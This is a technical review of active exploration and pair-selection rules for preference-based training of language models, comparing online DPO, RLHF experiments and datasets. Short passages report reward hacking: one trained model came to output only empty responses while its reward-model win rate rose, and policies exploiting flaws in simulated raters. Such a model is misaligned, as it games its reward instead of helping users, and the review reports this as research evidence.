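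*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for linear features, measuring coverage by how much the features vary. Let $C$ be that measure, $R$ a bound on the size of the policy's weights, and $\epsilon$ the error allowed in them. Ignoring constants and minor factors, training only on the reference policy's samples can require $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, while online DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is a million comparisons for training on the reference policy's samples and about 46,000 for online DPO. Updating the policy reduces the number of comparisons needed later, but the first batch must still contain about $C$ comparisons.

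Another proposal is to draw half the responses from a fixed design that covers all the feature directions. The number of comparisons then no longer depends on coverage, and two rounds are enough. But computing the design requires going through the possible responses to every prompt, and someone has to write the responses it includes.

Training can also narrow the pool. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025). After training, a small set of samples was more likely than before to include a correct answer, but a large set was less likely to. A team that samples large pools should therefore check whether its updates have made some good answers harder to find.

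### Temperature, prompts and other models

Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest way to get more varied responses. It makes the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) more even. If the model is choosing between two tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the probability of a 1% token to 4.5%. If a good answer requires two such tokens, the chance of getting both rises from 0.01% to 0.2%. But if the answer also has 200 ordinary tokens, each with a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, the chance of avoiding every mistake falls from 13% to 0.01%. This loss far outweighs the gain.

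Tuyls and colleagues found signs of this problem on mathematics questions. They tested ordinary sampling, low and high temperatures, and two methods that cut off unlikely tokens. Selecting varied answers from the pool made finding a correct one three to six times as efficient under every setting except high temperature. They suspect that high temperature produces incoherent answers that look novel but are no more likely to be correct.

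*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) points out that because samples repeat, each addition to a pool captures less new probability on average. Removing duplicates by taking the most likely distinct responses captures the most probability, but it favors responses the model already gives often.

A team can also prompt the model for variety, for example by having it list ten approaches and then write an answer using each. If 1% of such lists included the unusual proof method, a hundred lists would probably be enough to find it. The sampling settings that Tuyls and colleagues compared don't include such prompts, which may produce mostly superficial differences. A team can easily check whether they work for a given task by counting the distinct approaches in the answers.

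Responses from other models can help more directly, because Foster and colleagues assume in their lower bound that every response comes from the reference policy or a related one. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that when a different language model supplies the data, that model's coverage is what matters. Suppose the team's own model produces the unusual proof 0.01% of the time and another model produces it 1% of the time. Taking 50 samples from each, instead of 100 from the team's own model, raises the chance of finding the proof from 1% to 40%. The ActiveUltraFeedback project draws responses from 30 models.

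Finding a response elsewhere doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will give it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward lead of 1, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 22,000. A response that starts at one in 100 million would still appear only about 0.02% of the time. To make it more common, the team would have to weaken the KL penalty or first fine-tune the reference policy on examples of the new type.

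### Exploration in representation space

RepExp, a method from Tuyls and colleagues, uses a language model's internal features to look for novel responses. It represents each response as a vector $h$ of 512 numbers, much as DEPO does, then repeatedly picks the response with the largest $h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$. The matrix $\Sigma$ adds up the features of the responses picked so far, so a near-copy of an earlier pick gets a low score. The formula resembles the confidence width for comparisons, but it measures novelty within a pool and ignores reward.

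With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RepExp improved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer by about 50% on four mathematics and coding benchmarks. The gains were largest on the hardest questions, while the weakest models got no benefit or did worse. In a test on protein sequences, checked by software rather than in a laboratory, it found a plausible candidate after 6.7 checks on average, compared with 240 for random selection. RepExp reduces only the number of checks, since it still needs a large pool to pick from.

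Two variants change what the model writes. One adds a novelty bonus to each possible next token. On 200 hard mathematics questions, it solved fewer than ordinary sampling when the number of samples per question was small, and more only after roughly 500 to 600 samples. The other adds the bonus to the reward during GRPO training. On questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 80 samples from the resulting model did as well as 256 from a model trained without the bonus. The resulting model's answers were also less likely under the original model, which suggests that training moved the model toward responses it had rarely given before.

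Another method pushes samples apart while the model generates them. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that refine a whole text in parallel. The method found at least one correct answer for 54% of 61 grade-school problems that ordinary sampling never solved. It did so for only 17% of the unsolved problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, because it found fewer new answers there. A second round of ordinary sampling would probably have solved some of these problems too. The method brought no gain on grade-school problems where more than 35% of the model's samples were already correct, as the pool formula predicts.

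A program can check the answers to all of these tasks. Tuyls and colleagues leave exploration without such checks to future work and mention the risk that the policy will exploit errors in the reward. A novelty bonus would probably increase that risk when the reward model is trained on human preferences.

### When a pool of 100 is enough

For many tasks, a strong model's pool probably already contains good responses. Foster and colleagues cite several studies that found favorable coverage in existing models. In ordinary chat, quality also tends to vary by degree. If the rewards of samples are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 averages 1.8 above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9, so going from 100 samples to 10,000 adds less than going from one to 16. Rich pools may help explain why random selection is often hard to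 beat. A small pool is more limiting when one kind of answer is far better than the rest and the model rarely gives it, as with a correct proof of a difficult theorem.

A team can find out which situation it faces by drawing 10,000 responses to each of 200 prompts and plotting the best reward against pool size. If the curve is flat beyond 100 responses, larger pools are not worth sampling. A reward model can do the initial scoring, but people should compare the best of 100 with the best of 10,000, because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a poor response that the reward model overrates.

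That test can't detect types that are absent from all 10,000 samples. The team therefore also needs answers from experts or other models, and should measure how often raters prefer them to the best of 100 samples from the model. When an outside answer wins, someone can check whether any of the model's samples take the same approach. If none of 100 samples do, the approach could still make up as much as about 3% of the model's answers, with 95% confidence. If none of 30,000 do, the limit is about 0.01%. The log-probability of the outside answer's exact text is a poor substitute for this check, because even a common approach can be worded in countless ways. Chen, Huang and colleagues note that one generally can't estimate coverage directly, because the target policy's probabilities are unknown. An exception is training a model to imitate a teacher whose probabilities are available.

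An experiment with a fixed number of labels could show whether the selection method or the pool limits the model. It would compare random selection with an active selection rule on pools of 20, 100 and 1,000 samples, and on another pool that includes outside answers. Raters should compare single answers from the trained policies with the outside answers, because a best-of-100 test on the original model would again leave out the types of answer missing from its samples.

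## Measured gains over passive sampling

Researchers often compare an active method with training on a fixed set of comparisons, which mixes the benefit of active exploration with that of fresh responses from the current policy. Measuring the benefit of active exploration alone requires a baseline that also samples from its current policy and gets the same number of labels, but compares random pairs. Even that baseline explores a little, because ordinary online training explores passively through the randomness of the policy's samples, as Chen and colleagues point out.

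### What fresh responses contribute

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit of fresh responses without active exploration. In place of human raters, a preference model with 11 billion parameters relabeled the response pairs in four public datasets. The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on those pairs. The team also trained a second preference model, with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs, then used it to label new responses that the online policy wrote throughout training.

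The online policy never received a new label from the simulated rater. It still had a higher peak win rate than the offline policy on all four datasets, and a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Tuning doesn't explain the gap, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy.

They also tested whether the online policy did better simply because it saw more varied responses. They trained an offline policy on all of the online policy's data, with the same responses and labels but in shuffled order. This helped little except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Shuffling the data only slightly did no harm, so it seems to matter that a policy trains on the kind of responses it currently gives. Training on pairs from the finished online policy also worked badly, even though these responses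 were much better than the starting model's. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better.

The effect of data order depends on the training method. When the policy learned to imitate the winning response, shuffled data worked about as well as online data. With larger policies, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of the three tasks.

Later work with stronger models also found a large benefit. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat prompts, with a reward model as the rater. With GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 27.3% to 53.2%, and online DPO raised it to 83.1%. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO reached 38.3% and online DPO reached 60.1%. Some of the gain may be spurious,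 because the reward model tends to give long answers higher scores and the online model's answers grew longer.

The policy that writes the responses doesn't have to be fully up to date. When Lanchantin and colleagues updated it only every ten training steps, the win rate was 81.6% with GPT-4 as the judge. On mathematics problems, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step. Annotation teams can therefore collect labels in batches without losing much performance.

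But fresh responses don't help every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, compared them with existing responses from the UltraFeedback dataset and had the same preference model label both. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, in percentage points, after one round of DPO:

| Model | Existing responses | Fresh responses |
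|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

After a round of training on the existing responses, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from training on fresh responses but only 3.0 from training on more of the existing ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied data to learn what people prefer, and later benefits more from high-quality responses.

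### Ten times fewer labels at Google DeepMind

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), in which Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms for training Gemma 9B on about 200,000 prompts. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and fit to human choices provided the feedback. Offline RLHF collects all its choices before training. Periodic RLHF alternates between collecting choices and retraining. Online RLHF updates the reward model and the policy after every batch and compares random pairs. The fourth adds what Asghari and colleagues call information-directed exploration to online RLHF.

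For each batch of 64 prompts, the exploring algorithm does the following:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the preference in every pair.
3. The learner sends the simulator the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the ensemble.
4. The choices update the main reward model first, then each of the 100 networks with the main model's features held fixed.
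5. The main reward model scores the policy's responses, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well.

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then suddenly got worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

The exploring algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. But this tenfold reduction comes from online learning and exploration together. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, plain online and periodic RLHF also improved on offline RLHF but didn't match the exploring version. So exploration seems to reduce the number of labels needed, but by less than a factor of ten. If plain online RLHF needed 60,000 labels to reach the same win rate, for example, exploration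 would account for a threefold reduction and online learning for the rest.

Even the gap between the two online versions can't be attributed to exploration alone, because their reward models also differ. The three other algorithms compute the reward with a single linear layer on top of the language model. The exploring version's main reward model has two hidden layers of 1,024 units instead, so it may be more accurate even when trained on the same labels. Comparing the exploring version with one that uses the same larger reward head but random pairs would isolate the effect of exploration.

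Some of the benefit may also come from avoiding near-duplicates. In one example, where the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the ensemble's predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral." If 13 of the 16 responses classified the comment as positive and three as neutral, a random pair would contain two different answers only about a third of the time. The ensemble had not yet been trained on any labels, so its disagreement came from the networks' random starting weights and the differences between the responses. A much simpler rule that avoids pairing responses with the same meaning might achieve part of the gain.

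### How the tenfold figure becomes a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues expect their algorithm with a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion. They didn't measure this. They fit the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each method, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants, and then extended the curves.

The two headline figures give a rough estimate of how the curves differ. If 20,000 labels with the exploring algorithm match 200,000 with offline RLHF, and 1 million match 1 billion, then the exponent $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring algorithm ($\log 5{,}000 / \log 50$). The estimated saving then grows about fifteenfold for every tenfold increase in the exploring algorithm's labels.

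The result is very sensitive to the fit. If the offline exponent were 20% higher, and the exploring algorithm with 20,000 labels still matched the offline one with 200,000, the saving at a million labels would be about 240-fold. The result also requires the offline curve to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the headline comparison. The formula assumes that win rates keep rising toward 100%, but all the curves in the Gemini Nano experiment leveled off. If the exploring algorithm leveled off first, its advantage would shrink as labels accumulated.

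The measured tenfold saving is much better evidence than the thousandfold one, which amounts to a guess about what happens beyond the data.

### Why infomax did well this time

The selection rule in step 3 is infomax. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues, from the same research group, found that infomax did well early on but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Infomax may have worked better in 2026 because the learner used its reward model differently.

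The 2024 experiment used the reward model only to pick the best of 100 responses. An error in a response's reward mattered only if it changed which response came first. In the 2026 experiment, the reward model scored responses during reinforcement learning, so an error on any common response could push the policy in the wrong direction. Information about mediocre responses is more useful in that case.

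The responses also improved as the policy trained. In the four-response example, infomax compares the two bad responses, C and D. If the policy gives each response 25%, a pool of 16 contains both C and D 98% of the time. The best regularized policy with $\beta = 0.5$ gives C and D a combined 2%, so a pool contains both only about 2% of the time. Infomax therefore wastes fewer labels on bad responses as the policy learns to avoid them. The language model in 2024 never changed, so its pools contained as many bad responses at the end as at the beginning.

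A third possibility is that the uncertainty estimates were better in 2026. If predictions are normally distributed, a variance estimated from ten independent heads is typically off by 47%, and one estimated from 100 heads by 14%. Infomax picks the pairs with the largest estimates, so it tends to pick pairs whose variance it overestimates. In 2024 it chose from 4,950 pairs using ten heads, compared with 120 pairs and 100 networks in 2026. Double Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it never ranks pairs by variance.

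Training the policy seems the most likely explanation. SEA also trained its policy, and there too a purely uncertainty-based rule beat double Thompson sampling, though perhaps because the policy learned from the compared pairs themselves. None of the four algorithms in the 2026 comparison used double Thompson sampling, so the result shows only that infomax, combined with a better reward head, beat random pairs, not that infomax is now the better rule.

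### A test in which random pairs did better

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, published in April 2026, reaches a much less favorable conclusion about active selection. For the study, Oh, Lee and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO. Both the active and the random learner compared responses from their current policies, so both benefited equally from fresh responses. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples each. The raters included three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

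Across 27 combinations of dataset, rater and model, random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 and active selection in ten. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. With GPT-5 models as raters, however, random selection did better every time. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Task and rater | Model | Random | Active |
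|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |
| General instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 |
| General instructions, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 |

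In two of these settings, the model trained with active selection didn't even beat its starting point.

Oh and colleagues conclude that modern models' own samples are already so informative that random pairs are good enough. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why active selection was often clearly worse. The selection rule is probably part of the reason. It is a version of APL that first picks the prompts where the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability over many responses, and then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

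Neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty. A prompt for boat names has high entropy because there are many acceptable answers, and more labels wouldn't reduce it. A large reward difference means the policy is already confident about which response is better. If the difference is 3 and the rater agrees, the DPO update is only a tenth as strong as it would be for a pair with equal implicit rewards. Infomax would skip such a pair if the ensemble agreed on it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this version of APL but little evidence about ensembles. Oh and colleagues list using a single active rule as a limitation.

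Weaker updates might also explain the one benefit of active selection, which was that it less often caused a large drop in benchmark accuracy. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 settings with random selection and in three with active selection. Gemma-2B on harmlessness was the clearest case. With one reward model as the rater, its average accuracy fell by 9.6 points under random selection and rose by 0.1 under active selection.

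Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilize fragile models, but the evidence is thin. The averages and standard deviations are consistent with about one ruined run out of three in each affected setting. That would mean roughly six ruined runs without active selection and three with it, out of 81 each, a difference that could easily be chance. Active selection also didn't always help. On general instructions with a weak reward model, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average under active selection but gained 1.1 under random selection.

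### Comparing the designs

The experiments differ in so many ways that one can't simply average their results:

| Experiment | Selection rule | What is trained | Rater | Passive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Double Thompson sampling or infomax, 10 heads | Reward heads on a frozen model | Reward model based on Gemini Pro | Random pairs from the frozen model |
| Liu and colleagues (SEA) | Thompson sampling with an uncertain opponent, 20 heads | Reward heads and a policy of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | Reward model with 8 billion parameters | Online training with random pairs |
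| Asghari and colleagues | Infomax, 100 networks | Reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Offline, periodic and online RLHF |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Policy entropy, then reward margin | Added LoRA weights in policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Three reward models and three GPT-5 models | Online DPO with random pairs |

The three experiments with reward ensembles found gains, and the one without an ensemble didn't. This is what we would expect if epistemic uncertainty is what matters, but the experiments also differ in training method and model. The controlled tests of AERO and AE-Borda described earlier also favored selection based on uncertainty. A more direct test would add infomax to the setup of Oh and colleagues, with the same models and raters.

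The studies also measure success differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues report how many labels a learner needs to reach a given win rate, while Oh and colleagues report win rates after a fixed amount of training. A large saving in labels can correspond to a small difference in win rate. Suppose the win rate follows the fitted curve above with $b = 0.1$ and is 70% with 20,000 labels. It would rise to 71% with 30,000 labels and only 76% with 200,000. A rule that saved a third of the labels would therefore gain about one point at a fixed budget, a difference that could easily go undetected in three runs. Active selection could have saved a modest number of labels where the two methods looked equal, but this can't explain why it was 19 points behind with Qwen3-1.7B.

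The small number of runs limits all these comparisons. Dwaracherla and colleagues averaged five runs, while Liu and colleagues and Oh and colleagues each used three. If each method's results have a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so only a difference of five points or more would be fairly convincing.

The overhead of selection also varies a great deal. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a cycle of collecting labels and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. But active selection doesn't inherently take this much longer. Asghari and colleagues' plain online algorithm generates 16 responses per prompt, as does their exploring version, so exploring requires no extra text generation. The exploring version's additional networks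 increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

As with AERO, the extra computing time would matter much less with human raters. If a cycle covers 64 comparisons at five minutes each, the raters spend more than five hours on them. Selection adds about three minutes, so saving 1% of the labels would make up for that time.

### Simulated raters

For all the results in the table, models compared the responses in place of people. Repeating an experiment with several selection rules and random seeds would otherwise require hundreds of thousands of human judgments. But there are several reasons to doubt how well the savings carry over to human raters.

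The same simulator often supplies the training labels and judges the final policy, as in both Google DeepMind experiments. If the simulator has a flaw, a policy that exploits it gets a higher score, and a more efficient learner may find the flaw sooner. In an extreme example from *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering during training with one reward model, until all 16 sampled responses were empty, while its win rate according to that reward model rose above 70%. The problem showed up in the benchmark tests. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes an active pipeline for building preference datasets, also warns that such methods may amplify the biases of annotators and judges.

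Real raters also differ from one another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models in which each rater $j$ has a reliability $\beta_j$. In the simplest form, a rater prefers the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\beta_j \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference. If $\Delta = 1$, a rater with reliability 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with reliability 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Establishing which response is better takes about ten times as many answers from the second rater. A simulator with a single reward function and a fixed level of noise leaves out these differences. The review suggests choosing the rater as well as the comparison, which none of the four experiments above tried.

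The noise in human labels may also depend on which pairs the learner selects. Infomax selects pairs on which the ensemble disagrees, and these probably include unusual answers and difficult subjects. If people find such pairs harder to judge, each label would carry less information than a simulator's. But infomax also avoids near-identical pairs, which people find hard to judge, so the noise could instead be lower.

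The closest evidence from people comes from tests on existing human judgments, in which BAL-PM needed fewer labels than passive sampling but Gleave and Irving's ensemble did not. Neither test involved a policy that improved as labels arrived.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these selection rules for language models with live human raters. The practical obstacles are probably manageable. Rapidata's *Online RLHF* service already offers human rankings during the training of image models, at about three to eight seconds per training step, according to its website. Reading two long answers takes much longer than looking at two pictures, but Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that a policy can tolerate some delay between updates.

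A live test could use fewer labels than the 200,000 in the offline baseline. One group of raters could compare random pairs from the current policy and another could compare pairs chosen by infomax, with 20,000 labels per group. At five minutes per comparison, this would take about 3,300 hours, or 1.7 years of full-time work for one person. With 64 people in each group working in parallel, the labeling would take 26 hours. A separate group should then judge the two final policies without knowing which is which.

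## Whether comparisons that minimize regret make good training data

As a learner gets better at avoiding regret, it more often compares two excellent responses. This is good for the users of a chat service. But teams often save the comparisons and train other models on them, usually with DPO, and those models may learn very little from a choice between two excellent responses. If so, a selection rule could meet its regret guarantee and still produce worse training data than random pairs.

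### The ActiveUltraFeedback experiment

This is what the *ActiveUltraFeedback* team found, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They built datasets from the same 60,000 or so prompts with nine selection methods, then compared the models trained on each. The pipeline handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each write a response.
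2. An ensemble of 20 reward heads on a frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model estimates each response's reward, with an uncertainty.
3. The selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A large Qwen model scores both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average wins.
5. The heads train on the labels collected so far.

The team doesn't use the ensemble after that. They train Tulu 3 8B, an openly documented model based on Llama, on the finished dataset with DPO. They then test it on grade-school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. They also train an ordinary reward model on the same pairs and test it on RewardBench 2. The table gives gains over the starting model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, and the judge's average scores for the winners and losers in each dataset.

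| Selection rule | DPO, mean gain | Reward model, gain | Winners' score | Losers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
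| Best against worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| Qwen 32B against Qwen 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, the two rules with regret guarantees, gained at most half as much as random pairs. The two new rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, gained more than twice as much as random pairs, and needed 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons to beat 60,000 random pairs. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for a large part of these averages, but the order is similar without it (0.083 for double reverse Thompson sampling, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.019 for double Thompson sampling). The pattern also held on three other prompt collections.

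The ranking is different for reward models. Infomax, which tied for last under DPO, did better than random pairs by 0.019, just below the 0.02 that the team treats as meaningful. The two regret rules were still clearly worse than random pairs.

The figures for the new rules are probably a little high, because the team tuned each active rule's settings on the benchmarks. Over five random seeds, double reverse Thompson sampling averaged 0.114 under DPO and DeltaUCB averaged 0.101, both still far ahead of random pairs. But reward models trained on their pairs averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as with random pairs. Those runs may have used the settings tuned for DPO. Either way, the evidence that the new rules help is much stronger for DPO than for reward models.

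### Rules that look for a gap

All the active rules in the experiment start from a lower and an upper bound on each response's reward. Double reverse Thompson sampling makes two sets of random draws between these bounds, as double Thompson sampling does in this experiment, but picks the response with the highest draw in the first set and the one with the lowest in the second. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest reward gap the bounds allow, measured from one response's upper bound to the other's lower bound.

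Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, designed MaxMinLCB as a game between a leader and a follower. The learner makes a pessimistic estimate of each candidate's chance of beating each rival. The leader picks the candidate whose lowest estimate is highest, and the follower picks the rival that gives that lowest estimate. They prove that the rule's preference-probability regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ times a measure of how complex the reward is. Pásztor and Krause also worked on *ActiveUltraFeedback*, so the experiment's result was unfavorable to a method they had helped design.

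The four responses from earlier show how differently the rules behave. The estimated rewards of A, B, C and D are again 1.0, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.2, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0. Each bound is one standard deviation from the estimate.

| Rule | Pair | Reward difference | Average-reward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
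| Infomax | C and D | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| DeltaUCB | B and D | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | A or B against C or D, most often A and D | 2.1 on average | 1.1 on average |

DeltaUCB chooses B over A because B's upper bound is higher (1.3 versus 1.2). Double reverse Thompson sampling picks A as the likely winner 70% of the time and D as the likely loser 60% of the time. Its regret is about eleven times that of double Thompson sampling, so neither new rule would suit a live service.

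### Does a small gap explain the bad results?

*ActiveUltraFeedback*'s explanation is that regret rules find good responses, so their pairs have small quality gaps, but DPO needs large gaps. The judge's scores confirm the first two claims. Winners under double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB averaged 4.86, close to the 4.93 from always taking the best of all 30 responses. The average gaps were 0.27 and 0.18 respectively, compared with 0.96 for random pairs and 2.78 for double reverse Thompson sampling.

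Infomax failed for a different reason. It mostly compared answers from small, older models, whose quality varies unpredictably, while the large models score so consistently well that the ensemble's uncertainty about their answers is low. Infomax's gap of 0.51 was larger than those of the regret rules, but its winning answers were mediocre.

It is harder to establish whether DPO needs large gaps. The new rules grew out of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when it could write a better one itself. One test used a Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised the average to 81, as the model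 turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing.

Geng and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model on 21 datasets, each pairing answers from two Qwen models of different sizes and always counting the larger model's answer as the winner. Performance rose as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. This fits the poor results of the regret rules, whose gaps are well below 0.55. But the gap for random pairs is above 0.55, so the leveling-off doesn't explain why the new rules did so much better than random. The gaps in the two experiments also aren't quite comparable, because the experiments used different judges and the smaller Qwen model's answer was sometimes the better one.

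Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find that the gap in quality between the winner and loser matters much less than the quality of the winner. They also trained the Tulu model, and sorted five responses to each prompt from best to worst. Training with the best response as the winner and the worst as the loser gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 36.5%. Changing the loser to the second-best response lowered the score to 33.6%, while changing the winner to the second-worst response lowered it to 25.8%. In another test, they kept the winners the same and more than tripled the gap by choosing worse losers, which gained 0.8 points.

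If only the winner's quality mattered, double Thompson sampling should have done better than double reverse Thompson sampling, because its winners scored slightly higher. A theorem by Pan and colleagues suggests why it didn't. Suppose winners and losers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

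If winners and losers have the same distribution, the ratio between the two distributions is 1 everywhere and DPO returns the reference policy. The regret rules come close to this case because they draw both winners and losers mostly from the same recent, large models. Once the two distributions clearly differ, making the losers worse adds little.

Two strong answers can still make a good pair if one is clearly better. *AIR* (2025) reports that models trained on pairs scored 9 and 7 did better than models trained on pairs scored 3 and 1, though the margin was the same.

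The choice of candidate models matters as much as the rule for pairing their answers. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* ran double reverse Thompson sampling on only the 15 largest models, the gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, no better than double Thompson sampling. With the five largest and five smallest models, it was 0.090. The gap in quality between the large models' answers may be too small. Or both answers may have been so far above Tulu's own level that DPO taught it to avoid good answers. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened with two of their datasets, where a 72-billion-parameter model's answers beat those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. Training on these datasets made Tulu worse, and the probabilities of both the winning and losing answers fell. Pairing strong answers with Tulu's own would help separate the two explanations, because it provides a large gap without penalizing strong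 answers.

The results also depend on the training method. The team repeated the comparison with IPO, which trains the model toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and SimPO, which uses no reference policy and adjusts for response length.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
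| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

With IPO, double Thompson sampling did as well as random pairs and DeltaUCB, so pairs with small gaps aren't always useless. However, its gain was uneven, with AlpacaEval 2 rising by 0.48 and instruction following falling by 0.07. With SimPO, random pairs came close to the new rules, although their average gap was about a third as large. Double reverse Thompson sampling had the highest mean of the six rules with every method, but the idea that training needs large gaps fits the DPO results better than the IPO or SimPO results.

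### Informative labels and useful labels

The best DPO result in the experiment came from pairing answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one and counting the larger model's answer as the winner. The winner was so predictable that nobody needed to judge the pairs. Geng and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset. It chose the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels did not raise the average score (62.9, against 63.4 when the larger model's answer always won).

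Statistical theory recommends the opposite, because a label measures a reward difference most precisely when the two rewards are equal, where the logistic curve is steepest. The slope is 0.25 for A and B and 0.09 for A and D, so a hundred labels estimate the reward difference with a standard error of 0.20 for A and B and 0.33 for A and D.

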